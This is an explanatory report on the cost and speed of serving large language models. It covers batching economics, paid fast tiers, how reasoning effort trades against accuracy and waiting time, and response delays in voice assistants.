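A GPU costs the same per hour however many people it serves. The cost of a token therefore depends on how many tokens the machine produces in that hour:

cost per token = GPUs × price per GPU-second ÷ (batch size × output speed)

Epoch AI begins with the simplest case, in which prompts are short and communication between chips takes no time. Each pass then takes as long as the slower of two jobs, reading the weights and doing the arithmetic:

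time per pass = the larger of p × N ÷ B and 2 × N × b ÷ C

Here N is the number of parameters, p the bytes per parameter, B the memory bandwidth, b the batch size and C the operations per second. The two jobs take equally long when

b = p × C ÷ (2 × B)

For an H100 with 16-bit weights, p is 2, C is 10¹⁵ and B is 3.3 × 10¹², so the critical batch size is 303 requests. Model size cancels out, so this number is the same for any dense model on that chip.

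The table shows what this means for a dense model with 70 billion parameters on eight H100s, at $2 per GPU per hour.

| Users in the batch | Tokens per second for each user | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 189 | $23.57 |
| 10 | 189 | $2.36 |
| 100 | 189 | $0.24 |
| 303 | 189 | $0.08 |
| 606 | 94 | $0.08 |

Up to 303 users, each new user lowers the cost without slowing anyone down. Beyond that, extra users slow everyone down and don't lower the cost further. If these were the only effects, every provider would choose the critical batch size and have no reason to sell a faster tier.

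Mixture-of-experts models need much larger batches than dense models, because the GPU has to read every expert's weights for a large batch, while each token uses only a few experts. The critical batch size grows in proportion to the ratio of total to active parameters. For DeepSeek-V4-Pro that ratio is about 33, so H100s would need roughly 10,000 simultaneous requests to keep their arithmetic units busy.

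### The frontier of speed against cost

Extra speed costs more because chips have to exchange results, and the provider pays for the chips while they wait. The next table uses Epoch AI's simple formula for Llama 3 70B, including communication delays, and adds the cost at the critical batch size.

| GPUs | Output speed | Cost per token, compared with one GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 tokens/s | 1.0 |
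| 8 | 154 tokens/s | 1.2 |
| 16 | 219 tokens/s | 1.7 |
| 26 | 235 tokens/s | 2.6 |

Going from one GPU to eight makes the model more than six times as fast and raises the cost by about 20%. Going from 16 to 26 increases speed by only 7% but raises the cost by 50%. For large dense models in general, Epoch AI finds that running at the highest speed costs about three times the minimum.

It considers that figure unrealistically low because the formula ignores how much data the links between chips can carry. Every user in the batch adds data to each exchange. With 100 users per GPU and 10,000 numbers per token, this data adds about 16 microseconds to each exchange. Over 320 exchanges, that comes to 5 milliseconds per token, which is longer than the whole pass takes at the simple formula's top speed. A provider can shorten the exchanges by shrinking the batch, but then fewer users share each read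 of the weights.

Epoch AI's fuller model includes this effect. It calculates speed and cost for many combinations of batch size and number of GPUs, and keeps those that no other combination beats on both. These form a curve called the Pareto frontier, along which a provider can gain speed only by spending more per token.

Nearly doubling DeepSeek-V3's speed can raise its cost per token more than 30-fold. In the setup that Epoch AI considers the best value for customers, 54 GPUs serve 247 users at 116 tokens per second each. The GPUs cost $108 an hour and produce about 103 million tokens in that time, or $1.05 per million tokens (Epoch AI gives $1.10). At the model's maximum speed of 215 tokens per second, 14 GPUs serve a single user, at a cost of about $36 per million tokens.

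Across the five models Epoch AI examined, the maximum speed was only 1.6 to 2 times the best-value speed. These estimates are for H100s and short prompts, and newer networks between GPUs are faster. Still, they suggest why a tier advertised at 8 or 14 times the standard speed may need a different kind of chip.

Long prompts raise the cost at any speed because the hardware must read each user's KV cache separately. Epoch AI gives the example of Mistral Large 2, a dense model with 123 billion parameters. With 100,000 tokens of context, reading one user's cache costs about $6 per million output tokens, and a larger batch doesn't reduce that cost.

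### How much buyers value speed

A provider still has to decide where on the curve to operate. Ege Erdil, who wrote the Epoch AI study, assumes that customers choose the service with the highest value of

(tokens per second)^α ÷ price per token

The exponent α measures how much buyers care about speed. If α were 0, they would buy the cheapest tokens regardless of speed. Erdil needed an α of about 3 to match the speeds and prices that Artificial Analysis recorded in 2024, which means that a token's value to buyers rises roughly with the cube of its speed.

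The study is inconsistent about this exponent. The text gives 3, including for the table of best-value setups for the five models, but that table's caption gives 4. A later table on quantization also uses 4, while one on speculative decoding uses 3. The exponent doesn't explain all the differences between the tables. For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, one table lists 69 tokens per second at $0.52 per million tokens as the best choice with an exponent of 3, and another lists 83 at $0.70 with an exponent of 4. By Erdil's formula, a buyer with an exponent of 3 would also prefer the second option, so the two tables probably differ in other assumptions too.

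Erdil inferred the exponent from what providers offered, not by asking buyers what they would pay. At the best point on a smooth curve, the exponent equals the percentage by which cost rises for 1% more speed. An exponent of 3 therefore means that providers stopped where a further 10% increase in speed would have raised the cost by about 33%, and an exponent of 4 means it would have raised the cost by about 46%.

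The cube rule applies only to small changes in speed. If it held for large ones, customers would pay up to 15.6 times the price for 2.5 times the speed. Nobody would then buy the standard tier if that speed were available at twice the price. The formula doesn't account for differences in how much customers value speed. Anthropic recommends fast mode for live debugging and rapid changes to code, and standard speed for batch jobs and long tasks that run unattended.

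### Paid speed tiers

Anthropic and OpenAI both sell faster versions of their leading models. The multiples below compare each tier with the same model at standard speed.

| Date in 2026 | Tier | Advertised speed | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 fast mode | 2.5 times | 6 times |
| August | GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast, limited preview | up to 14 times, 750 tokens/s | none announced |
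| September | GPT-6 Astra Ultrafast | up to 8 times in Codex | 6 times in the API |
| October | GPT-6.1 Sol Ultrafast | up to 8 times | 6 times |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 fast mode | up to 2.5 times | 2 times |

Willison (2026), in *Claude*, reported on the day the first fast mode appeared that it cost $30 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens through the API, the service developers' own programs use to call a model. These prices were six times the usual $5 and $25, though Anthropic halved the fast prices until 16 February. The Decoder's *Anthropic's new Claude Fast Mode trades your wallet for speed* shows the same sixfold increase for prompts above 200,000 tokens, where output cost $225 per million.

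Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists prices for Fable 5.2 of $8 and $40 at standard speed and $16 and $80 in fast mode. The Ultrafast prices come from OpenAI's price list, which also includes the cheaper Fast mode at twice the standard rate. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced the August preview without a price.

OpenAI's Fast mode, called Priority processing until 30 July, began as a way to avoid slowdowns when the service was busy. According to OpenAI's *Fast mode for API Customers*, it still provides steadier speed at peak times, and it also runs GPT-5.6 Sol up to 2.5 times as fast. Some customers may be paying mainly for the steadier speed.

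Fast tiers also charge more for input, even though Anthropic's, for one, doesn't promise a shorter wait for the first token. Switching to a fast tier mid-conversation can be expensive too. Anthropic keeps separate caches for the two speeds, so it charges the full input price for the whole conversation so far on the first fast request. For a 500,000-token conversation on Fable 5.2, that is $8, compared with 10 cents to read the same text from the standard cache.

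### Measured speeds

Vercel routes developers' requests to many companies' models, and its *GPT-6 Astra (Fast)* listed 84 tokens per second for the paid Fast mode. Artificial Analysis measured 54 for the standard service at its highest effort setting, so Fast mode was about 1.6 times as fast by these figures. The two companies measure different traffic in different ways, so the exact ratio is uncertain, but the comparison suggests that a customer who expects 2.5 times the speed for twice the price may be disappointed.

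There is also indirect evidence for the speedup from Anthropic's tier. Cerebras, whose chips run Ultrafast, claims that its 750 tokens per second is five times the speed that Artificial Analysis reported for Claude Opus 4.8 in fast mode, which implies about 150 tokens per second for Opus 4.8. Cerebras doesn't give that model's standard speed, but Opus 5 runs at about 53 tokens per second by default, so a speedup of around 2.5 times is plausible.

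OpenAI advertises 300 tokens per second for GPT-6 Astra in Codex. That would be 5.6 times the 54 tokens per second that Artificial Analysis measured, well short of eight times.

These speeds also allow a rough estimate of what a customer pays for the time saved on a 10,000-token answer from GPT-6 Astra, excluding the cost of the input.

| Tier | Speed | Time to write the answer | Cost | Price per hour saved |
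|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 54 tokens/s | 185 s | $0.50 | – |
| Fast | 84 tokens/s | 119 s | $1.00 | $27 |
| Ultrafast | 300 tokens/s, advertised maximum | 33 s | $3.00 | $59 |

Either tier could be worth the money for a well-paid engineer who would otherwise be waiting, but neither is worth it for a job that runs overnight.

### Answer quality

Anthropic's claim that fast mode doesn't lower quality is credible. The company doesn't disclose its exact method, but it could be using smaller batches, which don't change the model's weights, or speculative decoding, which preserves the model's output probabilities.

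Ultrafast could change a model's answers in more ways, because moving a model to Cerebras wafers requires new low-level code and may require storing numbers in another format. Er reports that GPT-5.6 Sol finished GDPval, a set of professional tasks, 5.6 times as fast on Ultrafast as at standard speed, with "no quality degradation", but Cerebras ran that test itself. Cerebras also ran a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, on which Sol on Ultrafast took 11 hours and Claude Fable 5 took 78, with comparable accuracy. This compares two different models, so it doesn't show whether Ultrafast changes Sol's answers.

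Outsiders could check by running the same benchmark many times on both tiers. The accuracy index that Artificial Analysis launched in August wouldn't help, since it needs a reference copy of the official weights, and OpenAI and Anthropic don't release theirs.

### The falling price of fast mode

Anthropic's premium for fast mode has fallen. In February, 2.5 times the speed cost six times the standard price, and by November up to 2.5 times the speed cost twice the standard price. The surcharge per million output tokens fell from $125 on Opus 4.6 to $40 on Fable 5.2, even though Fable 5.2 has a higher standard price. Within the Opus line, fast mode's output price fell from $150 on Opus 4.6 to $50 on Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, then to $40 on Opus 5.5. The blog post *Claude Opus 4.8 Fast Mode* pointed out in May that Opus 4.8's fast mode was cheaper than the old fast mode but not cheaper than standard.

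A falling price doesn't prove that speed has become cheaper to provide. A user who gets 2.5 times the speed at six times the price per token pays 15 times as much per second, so Anthropic could have served a fifteenth as many users at once on the same chips and earned the same revenue. At November's prices, it would need to serve a fifth as many. Better software might explain the price drop, but Anthropic might also have set the initial price high to limit demand for an experimental service. The models also differ in size and design, and nobody outside the company knows its margins.

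OpenAI's Ultrafast prices have not fallen comparably. Ultrafast cost six times the standard price for both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol. For the GPT-6.2 models it costs three times the standard price, but only until the end of February 2027, when the multiple returns to six. Ultrafast output from GPT-6.2 Astra will then cost 20% less than from GPT-6 Astra, the same percentage cut as in the standard price.

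The best evidence would be the price of one model at one absolute speed over several years, but companies withdraw fast tiers too soon to provide it. Anthropic removed fast mode for Opus 4.7 in July 2026 and planned to remove it for Opus 4.8 on 30 November, about six months after launch.

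## Thinking time and answer quality in reasoning models

A reasoning model can generate text quickly and still take minutes to answer, because it writes its thinking first. At 50 tokens per second, about the default speed of leading models in 2026, 10,000 thinking tokens take 200 seconds. At 750 tokens per second, the highest speed OpenAI advertises for GPT-5.6 Sol, they take about 13 seconds.

Some models generate far more thinking tokens than others, so the models with the highest output speeds aren't always the quickest to finish. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Luna at low effort took the least time per task on the Intelligence Index in November 2026, at 0.6 minutes. Celeris-1 and K2 Horizon weren't among the four quickest models, although both generate more than 1,000 tokens per second.

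Developers accept the wait because thinking improves answers. In 2024, Snell, Lee and colleagues argued that using more computation when answering can improve a model's reasoning more than adding parameters can. OpenAI released o1 the same year. Companies now let customers choose how much a model thinks with an effort setting, which usually runs from low to extra high or max.

### Accuracy by effort setting

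*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon et al., 2026) compares effort settings on eight models. Two of its tests, AIME 2026 (30 competition mathematics problems) and GPQA Diamond (198 graduate-level science questions), need only a single response. Each model tried every AIME problem ten times and every GPQA question four times. The table gives the percentage of correct attempts for three of the models.

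| Model and test | No thinking | Low | Medium | High | Extra high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, AIME | 25.3 | 75.7 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, AIME | 55.3 | 96.7 | 97.7 | 99.7 | 99.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, AIME | 79.7 | 72.3 | 86.3 | 96.7 | 97.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, GPQA | 64.0 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 88.9 | 90.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, GPQA | 82.4 | 91.0 | 90.7 | 92.3 | 93.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, GPQA | 81.8 | 78.8 | 84.6 | 88.8 | 90.0 |

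Sol, the strongest of the GPT-5.6 models, gets most of the benefit of thinking from a small amount of it, while the smaller Luna keeps improving up to high effort. Claude Sonnet 5 did better with thinking turned off than at low effort, perhaps because with thinking off it worked through the problems in its visible answer.

Gains from more thinking level off early when a test is easy for the model. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (2026) tested whether models could pick the right meaning of a word in context. GPT-5.5 gained only 0.6 points between its lowest and highest settings, from 95.0% to 95.6%, while the much weaker GPT-5 Nano gained 7.3. Strong models can keep improving on harder work. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) graded how well models' predicted ranges captured the true values. Claude Fable 5.2's score was 12 times worse at low effort than at its default setting, and 5.5 times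 worse at medium.

Higher scores can require many more tokens. *Exstill* cites DeepSeek's figures for its V4.1-Flash model. The model's average score on eight reasoning tests rose from 67.1% to 76.3% when its effort setting was raised from 25 to 100, and it used about 2.5 times as many tokens at the higher setting. On AIME 2026, the average answer length grew from 4,600 to 11,400 tokens, which at 50 tokens per second would increase the wait from 92 to 228 seconds.

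*CaveBench* (2026) reports scores and token counts for GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 physical reasoning questions, each asking for a sequence of six events. The times below are calculated from average output length at two assumed speeds and exclude time to first token (TTFT).

| Effort | Output tokens | Fully correct answers | Time at 50 tokens/s | Time at 300 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 520 | 59.5% | 10 s | 1.7 s |
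| Medium | 1,266 | 67.0% | 25 s | 4.2 s |
| High | 3,330 | 73.0% | 67 s | 11 s |

Each step up used about 2.5 times as many tokens and added 6 to 7.5 points, so each similar gain took much longer than the last.

### When longer thinking lowers accuracy

Gemini 3.8 Flash's score on *CaveBench* also rose from 14% at low effort to 20.5% at medium, but it fell to 6% at high effort. The model wrote only 10% more tokens at high effort than at medium, which can hardly explain the drop, so the high setting may change its behaviour in some other way.

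In tasks with several steps, long thinking can keep a model from acting. *CLASHarness* (2026) reports that Gemini 3.5 Flash completed 13.5% of computer-use tasks at low effort and 3.0% at high. In 92% of its failed attempts at high effort, it repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of steps. It was the only one of ten models that did worse at high effort, while five improved. In *Argo-Bench* (2026), a test of business data analysis, GPT-6 and Claude models improved with every increase in effort, but Qwen 3.8 Max scored 26.3 at medium and 24.4 at high. Longer thinking filled Qwen's context window sooner, and Qwen was the only model to run out of context.

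The evidence of harm is more consistent for older open models, especially when researchers force them to keep thinking. In one test in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% as average thinking grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3% at 15,980. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found a smaller decline for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on GPQA Diamond. The model scored 41.4% with a budget of 2,000 tokens, 55.6% with 10,000 and 53.1% with 16,000. With the largest budget, 2.84 answers changed from right to wrong for every one that changed from wrong to right.

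In *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, Guan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for the point where thinking stops helping. They cut off the reasoning of six open models at many points and sampled 16 answers from each point. On average, 64% of the thinking tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and final accuracy was 9 points below the peak.

Part of that 9-point loss is probably a statistical effect. The highest of many noisy measurements tends to be too high, and on a multiple-choice test, unfinished reasoning can favour the right option by luck. The loss was 17 points on GPQA, which is multiple-choice, and less than 2 on a set of 500 mathematics problems. Still, 79% of the thinking on the mathematics problems came after the peak, and much of it was therefore unnecessary, though it did little harm.

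### Quality at a fixed deadline

Accuracy and speed can be combined in one measure, quality at a fixed deadline, which is the best score a model can reach within a given number of seconds. If a model generates tokens at a steady rate, an answer arrives in time when

output tokens ≤ output speed × (deadline − TTFT)

Faster serving lets a model think more before a deadline. In the *CaveBench* example, with a 12-second deadline and a speed of 50 tokens per second, GPT-6.1 Sol has time only for low effort and scores 59.5%. At 300 tokens per second, it could use high effort and score 73%, or stay at low effort and cut the wait from 10 seconds to 1.7. Doubling the speed adds about 5 points on this test at the same deadline. GPT-5.6 Sol already scores 96.7% on AIME at low effort, so extra speed there would mainly shorten the wait.

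This calculation assumes that every answer has average length. But hard questions often take longer, and thinking may help most on those questions.

Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) measured the effect of deadlines directly in *Late but Valuable*. Their models decided whether to accept or reject simulated laboratory samples, and a late answer counted as a rejection. Accepting a good sample earned 1 point, accepting a bad one lost 1, and rejecting either earned nothing. They recorded Claude Haiku 5.5's answers for 1,200 decisions with and without thinking, then scored the same answers against different deadlines. The table gives the average gain per decision.

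| Deadline | Without thinking | With thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1 s | 0.049 | 0.023 |
| 4 s | 0.049 | 0.046 |
| 6 s | 0.050 | 0.123 |
| 10 s | 0.050 | 0.160 |
| 60 s | 0.050 | 0.161 |

Thinking more than tripled the value of Haiku's decisions when there was enough time, but did worse than not thinking with a 2.1-second deadline. Only 45% of the thinking answers met that deadline, and the late ones would have been worth five times as much as those on time. Multiplying the on-time share by the average quality therefore predicted about twice the value that thinking delivered. In a repeat with 300 new decisions, late answers were again worth more, but thinking did slightly better than not thinking at 2.1 seconds, by a margin small enough to be chance.

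Barazandeh and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 5.5 at standard speed and on a faster tier at twice the price per token. On 480 decisions with a 2.1-second deadline, standard Opus delivered a value of 0.047 per decision, compared with 0.454 if late answers had counted. Claude Sonnet 5.5 without thinking did best at that deadline, with 0.284. At deadlines of 4 seconds or more, the faster Opus delivered the most value of the six configurations tested, but from 10 seconds on, standard Opus was within 0.02 of it. The extra speed therefore improved decisions mainly at deadlines of a few seconds. The comparison took place in one hour, so it doesn't show how the speeds vary with demand.

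Serving more users at once can reduce how much a model can think before a deadline. When Barazandeh and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU from 8 to 56, total output tripled, but the speed of each answer in thinking mode fell from 36 to 17 tokens per second. This cut the number of tokens the model could generate within a 45-second deadline from about 1,500 to about 600, and the share of thinking-mode answers that finished on time fell from 79% to 1.4%.

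### Token budgets and early stopping

A provider can also shorten the wait by limiting how much the model thinks. Asking the model to be brief works poorly. In *EdgeReasoning* (2025), a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model asked to stay within 128 tokens wrote four times as much as it did under an enforced limit. In *Timely Machine* (2026), models given a time limit in seconds all scored well below their usual results. DeepSeek-V3.2 and other reasoning models often ran out of time because they couldn't control how much they wrote.

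An enforced limit on thinking length guarantees a shorter wait but can greatly reduce accuracy. *Parason* (2026) tested an 8-billion-parameter model on AIME 2024 with different limits on its longest line of thought. Lowering the limit from 24,576 tokens to 16,384 reduced the model's score from 70.2% to 66.8%, and lowering it further to 8,192 reduced the score to 41.8%.

Guan and colleagues calculated how well such limits could work with perfect hindsight. Matching the accuracy of full thinking would take 71% of the usual thinking tokens if thinking were only switched on or off for each question, 35% if each question had its best token budget, and 14% if each attempt stopped at its own best point. Stopping each attempt at its best point could also raise accuracy from 72% to about 81%.

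In practice, the best stopping point isn't known in advance, and the published methods that Guan and colleagues tested fell short of these limits. *Parallel-Probe* (2026) reports that existing early-stopping methods can reduce accuracy when a model makes many attempts in parallel. They saved more than 10% of the tokens, but Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 68.6% to 63.2%.

### Training models to think less

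Developers can also reward short reasoning during training. *Engagement Process* (2026) tested two versions of a model trained without such a reward, one with a limit of 8,000 tokens and the other with 16,000. Both gave correct answers about 78% of the time. When asked to stay within 1,000 tokens, the 8,000-token version was both correct and within the limit on 28% of questions, and the 16,000-token version on 4%. The tighter training limit shortened many answers with no loss of accuracy, but the model still didn't learn to meet a strict limit.

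Effort settings often come from this kind of training. According to Sun and colleagues, Kimi K3's developers penalised attempts that exceeded a token budget, while DeepSeek combined models trained with different length penalties. Kimi K3's accuracy on AIME fell from 90.7% at max effort to 65.7% at low, the lowest thinking setting, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 95.3% at max and 96.3% at low, a difference too small to show that less thinking helped.

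### Choosing the effort automatically

Ideally, a system would think for a long time only when a question requires it. Some services already try to do this, such as GPT-5, which sends each request to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, according to *Exstill*. But choosing in advance is difficult. When Sun and colleagues asked models to pick an effort level based on the task description, the results were not consistently better than choosing at random. Barazandeh and colleagues built a controller that set the effort level according to the deadline, and it did no better than the best fixed setting.

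Retrying after a failure worked better. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest thinking setting and repeated it at the highest only if a check showed the first answer was wrong. On every test, this matched or exceeded the success rate of always using the highest setting. The median cost saving was 25% on AIME and 42% on GPQA.

However, the comparison favours this method because it allows two attempts at some questions, while the fixed setting allows only one. The method also needs a reliable way to recognise wrong answers, which most users don't have for science questions. Easy questions finish sooner, but hard ones take the combined time of both attempts.

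### Parallel attempts

A model can also try several lines of thought at once, in which case the wait depends on the longest one, though all of them use tokens. The simplest version generates several complete solutions and takes the most common answer. *ThreadWeaver* (2025) points out that this doesn't shorten the wait, because each attempt is still as long as a normal solution. A vote among 64 attempts also uses roughly 64 times as many tokens as one. *Parallel-Probe* compares the attempts' progress and stops some early. Compared with a 64-way vote, it shortened the longest attempt by more than 30% and reduced total tokens by more than 20%, with little loss of accuracy.

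Reducing the wait requires shorter attempts. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) reports that several parallel attempts without a thinking stage could beat one attempt with full thinking, in much less time. Picking the right attempt is a major difficulty. With thinking limited to 3,500 tokens per attempt on AIME 2024, at least one attempt was correct for 73% of problems, but the best selection method chose a correct answer for only 47%.

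*ParaThinker* (2025) trains a model to merge its parallel attempts into one answer. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 34.8% with two attempts to 43.3% with four and 48.1% with eight. The method stops every attempt when the first finishes, so eight attempts use about eight times as many thinking tokens as one of the same length. The waiting time barely increased, because the chip reads the weights once for all the attempts. These tests ran one question at a time, and on a busy server the extra attempts would compete with other users' requests.

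Other methods divide a problem into parts that the model can work on in parallel. In *Parason*, the last stage of training raised an 8-billion-parameter model's AIME 2024 score from 16.8% to 34.7% when the longest path was limited to 2,048 tokens, and from 41.8% to 60.3% when the limit was 8,192. Some of the gain may come from better reasoning rather than from working in parallel.

A service with a strict deadline can also request a quick answer and a thinking answer at the same time, and use the quick one only if the thinking one is late. Barazandeh and colleagues applied this rule to recorded Haiku answers. At a 2.1-second deadline, it delivered 0.052 per decision, compared with 0.035 for the better of the two modes alone. It cost 1.78 times as much as thinking alone and did not help at deadlines of 10 seconds or more. In a later live test at 2.1 and 4 seconds, the gain could not be distinguished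 from zero.

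## Response times for spoken conversation

People in conversation usually leave about 200 milliseconds between one speaker and the next. In late 2026, voice systems typically took about a second to start speaking, and some took several seconds when they reasoned before answering or looked something up.

### How quickly people reply

In 2009, Stivers and colleagues measured how quickly speakers of ten languages answered yes-or-no questions. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. The researchers counted nods and audible breaths as the start of a reply, so the words sometimes came later. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average gap of 59 milliseconds.

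People can't reply this quickly by waiting for silence. Levinson and Torreira (2015), in *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language*, estimate that a listener needs about 200 milliseconds to recognise a silence, because some consonants contain silences almost that long. Choosing between two replies that are already prepared takes another 350 milliseconds, for a total of 550. Yet 70–82% of speaker changes in three large collections of recorded speech took less than 500 milliseconds. Preparing even a single word from scratch takes at least 600 milliseconds.

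People must therefore start planning while the other person is still talking. Bögels, Magyari and Levinson (2015), in *Neural signatures of response planning occur midway through an incoming question*, recorded brain activity during a quiz and found that planning began within half a second of the answer becoming clear, sometimes several seconds before the question ended. Researchers dispute how early planning begins in ordinary conversation. *The use of content and timing to predict turn transitions* cites experiments in which listening interfered with a second task mainly in the last half second of the other person's turn, which suggests later planning. *Ultrasound measurements of interactive turn-taking in question-answer sequences* notes that many quick replies need little planning because they are only an "mm-hm" or begin with a filler.

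Listeners can read meaning into a long gap before a reply. Levinson and Torreira report that gaps of 700 milliseconds or more tend to precede refusals and other unwelcome replies, and that listeners in experiments begin to expect such replies at about 600 milliseconds. In one recorded call, a man asked whether someone would be in the office on Monday, heard nothing for two seconds and answered his own question, "Probably not." A slow voice assistant could seem reluctant or unsure for the same reason.

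### Delay thresholds

The International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, publishes delay limits for telephone engineers. Its *One-way transmission time* (2003), which is still in force, advises that most applications feel immediate if sound takes less than 150 milliseconds to travel from one person's mouth to the other's ear. It recommends that networks never take more than 400 milliseconds. The gap a caller hears before a reply grows by the delay in both directions, so 150 milliseconds each way turns a normal 200-millisecond gap into 500.

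| Delay | What it marks | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 150 ms, one way | Most calls feel immediate | Planning guidance informed by user tests |
| 200 ms | Typical gap between speakers | Recorded conversations |
| 400 ms, one way | Upper limit for a telephone network | Planning rule |
| 500 ms | Target for a voice system's reply | Industry rule of thumb |
| 600–700 ms | Silence starts to suggest a problem | Recorded conversations and experiments |

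The 500-millisecond target appears in *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a May 2026 news article. The target is reasonable because it is just below the point at which listeners start to read meaning into silence, but it doesn't mark a measured change in user behavior.

### The delay budget of a chained system

The older way to build a voice assistant is to chain separate programs together. One decides when the user has finished, another transcribes the speech, a language model writes a reply and a speech synthesizer reads it aloud. The silence that the user hears is roughly

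end-of-turn detection + transcription + TTFT + first sentence ÷ output speed + first synthesized audio + network

The first sentence appears here because many synthesizers need a whole sentence before they can start.

End-of-turn detection is difficult because people also pause within their turns. Levinson and Torreira cite measurements in which these pauses were about 140 milliseconds, or 25%, longer than the gaps between speakers, which implies averages of about 700 and 560 milliseconds. A system that waits for less than 700 milliseconds of silence will often interrupt someone who has only paused, but waiting longer delays every reply.

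Better detectors also use what the person has said. In *HiThink Turn* (2026), such a detector took 0.16 seconds on average, and the whole chain responded in 0.63 seconds. Transcription and synthesis together took at most the remaining 0.47 seconds, which also included the language model's time.

The budget below takes the language model's time to first full sentence from *Thinking While Speaking* (Srinivas, Englhardt and colleagues, 2025). Small models running on a laptop took 0.62 seconds in plain conversation, while Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 took 2.95 seconds. The network figure assumes, in each direction, the ITU's target of 40 milliseconds for a mobile network and 2,000 kilometres of optical fibre.

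| Step | Small model | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Detecting the end of the turn | 0.16 s | 0.16 s |
| Transcription and first synthesized audio | up to 0.47 s | up to 0.47 s |
| First sentence from the language model | 0.62 s | 2.95 s |
| Network, both ways | 0.10 s | 0.10 s |
| Total | up to 1.35 s | up to 3.68 s |

The language model takes the most time in both columns, and accounts for about 80% of the total in the frontier model's column. With a small model, a simple 0.7-second silence timer would take longer than the model.

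The figures come from different systems, but the small-model column agrees with a separate measurement. Its transcription, language model and synthesis times add up to at most 1.09 seconds, and *Shaping Opinion* (2026) reports an average of 1.04 seconds for the same three steps in its own system.

### Speech-to-speech and full-duplex models

A speech-to-speech model takes in audio and generates audio, which removes the separate transcription and synthesis steps. It may still depend on a turn detector, which decides when the user has finished speaking. According to OpenAI's *Continuous voice interaction with GPT-Live*, the large model in the company's earlier voice systems could start only after a detector had made that decision.

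Full-duplex models, which listen and speak at the same time, don't need the detector. They treat the two sides of the conversation as parallel streams and continually decide whether to speak, wait or stop. They still have to determine whether a pause ends a turn, but they can do this while processing the speech. *DuplexSLA* (2026) reports a delay of about 0.3 seconds for its full-duplex model, which handled 94% of turn endings and pauses correctly.

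The fastest reply isn't always the best. A model should stop quickly when the user interrupts but keep talking when the user only says "yeah". *M3-DuplexBench* (2026) therefore scores both a model's speed and how closely its timing matches a person's.

Full-duplex models have to keep up with live audio, which limits their size. Early ones were poor at reasoning. Moshi, from 2024, scored 4.4% on a test of 1,000 spoken reasoning questions (Artificial Analysis, *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*; *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*). The best systems of November 2026 scored above 99%.

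### Measured response times in 2026

Artificial Analysis also uses these questions to measure time to first audio, the delay before a system starts speaking. The table shows some of its results from 26 November 2026. The last column comes from a newer version of the test in *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026), which checks whether voice agents can complete realistic tasks while following a company's rules.

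| System | Time to first audio | Reasoning score | Agent task score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime, December 2024 version | 1.49 s | – | 27.9% |
| GPT-Live-1 with Astra | 1.34 s | 90.1% | 74.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 1.18 s | 91.7% | 30.1% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live, extended thinking | 1.35 s | 97.7% | 68.6% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 0.81 s | 98.5% | 71.6% |
| Phonic 1.1, high effort | 0.80 s | 99.5% | 82.8% |
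| Deepslate Opal | 0.44 s | 85.0% | 17.5% |
| StepAudio 3 Realtime | 8.83 s | 99.7% | – |

The median response time among the 39 systems with published times was 1.14 seconds, more than five times the typical gap between human speakers. Only Deepslate Opal and Raon SpeechChat, at 0.04 seconds, met the 500-millisecond target. Raon SpeechChat scored 57.5% on reasoning.

OpenAI's newest system, GPT-Live-1, starts speaking only 10% sooner than the company's December 2024 system, but it scores more than twice as high on agent tasks. Part of that gain may come from extra instructions that GPT-Live-1 received in the test and most other models did not. Still, leading text models show a similar pattern, as their default speeds have changed little while their abilities have grown. Grok Voice 3.0 and Phonic 1.1 were faster and more accurate than GPT-Live-1 on the reasoning questions, so a system can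 reach that level of ability with a shorter delay.

Time to first audio can make a system look faster than it is, because the first sound may not be part of the answer. GPT-Realtime-2, another OpenAI model, can open with a phrase such as "let me check that". Its time to first audio was nearly the same at minimal effort (1.12 seconds) and high effort (1.14 seconds), although its reasoning score rose from 71.8% to 96.6%. In May, its time to first audio at high effort had been 2.33 seconds. OpenAI may have made the model faster, or the measurement may now end at an opening phrase, before the answer starts.

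Completing a request can take much longer. *Voice Agents* (2026) describes a test in which people asked systems to carry out tasks with software tools. One real-time model replied in 96% of cases but took 6.89 seconds per task and completed only 60% of the tasks.

### How delay affects users

In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (Maslych, Hmaiti et al., 2025), 54 people talked to nine characters in virtual reality. The characters replied after 1.5, 4 or 6.5 seconds. Of the participants, 31 chose a character with the 1.5-second delay as their favourite, and 33 chose one with the 6.5-second delay as their least favourite.

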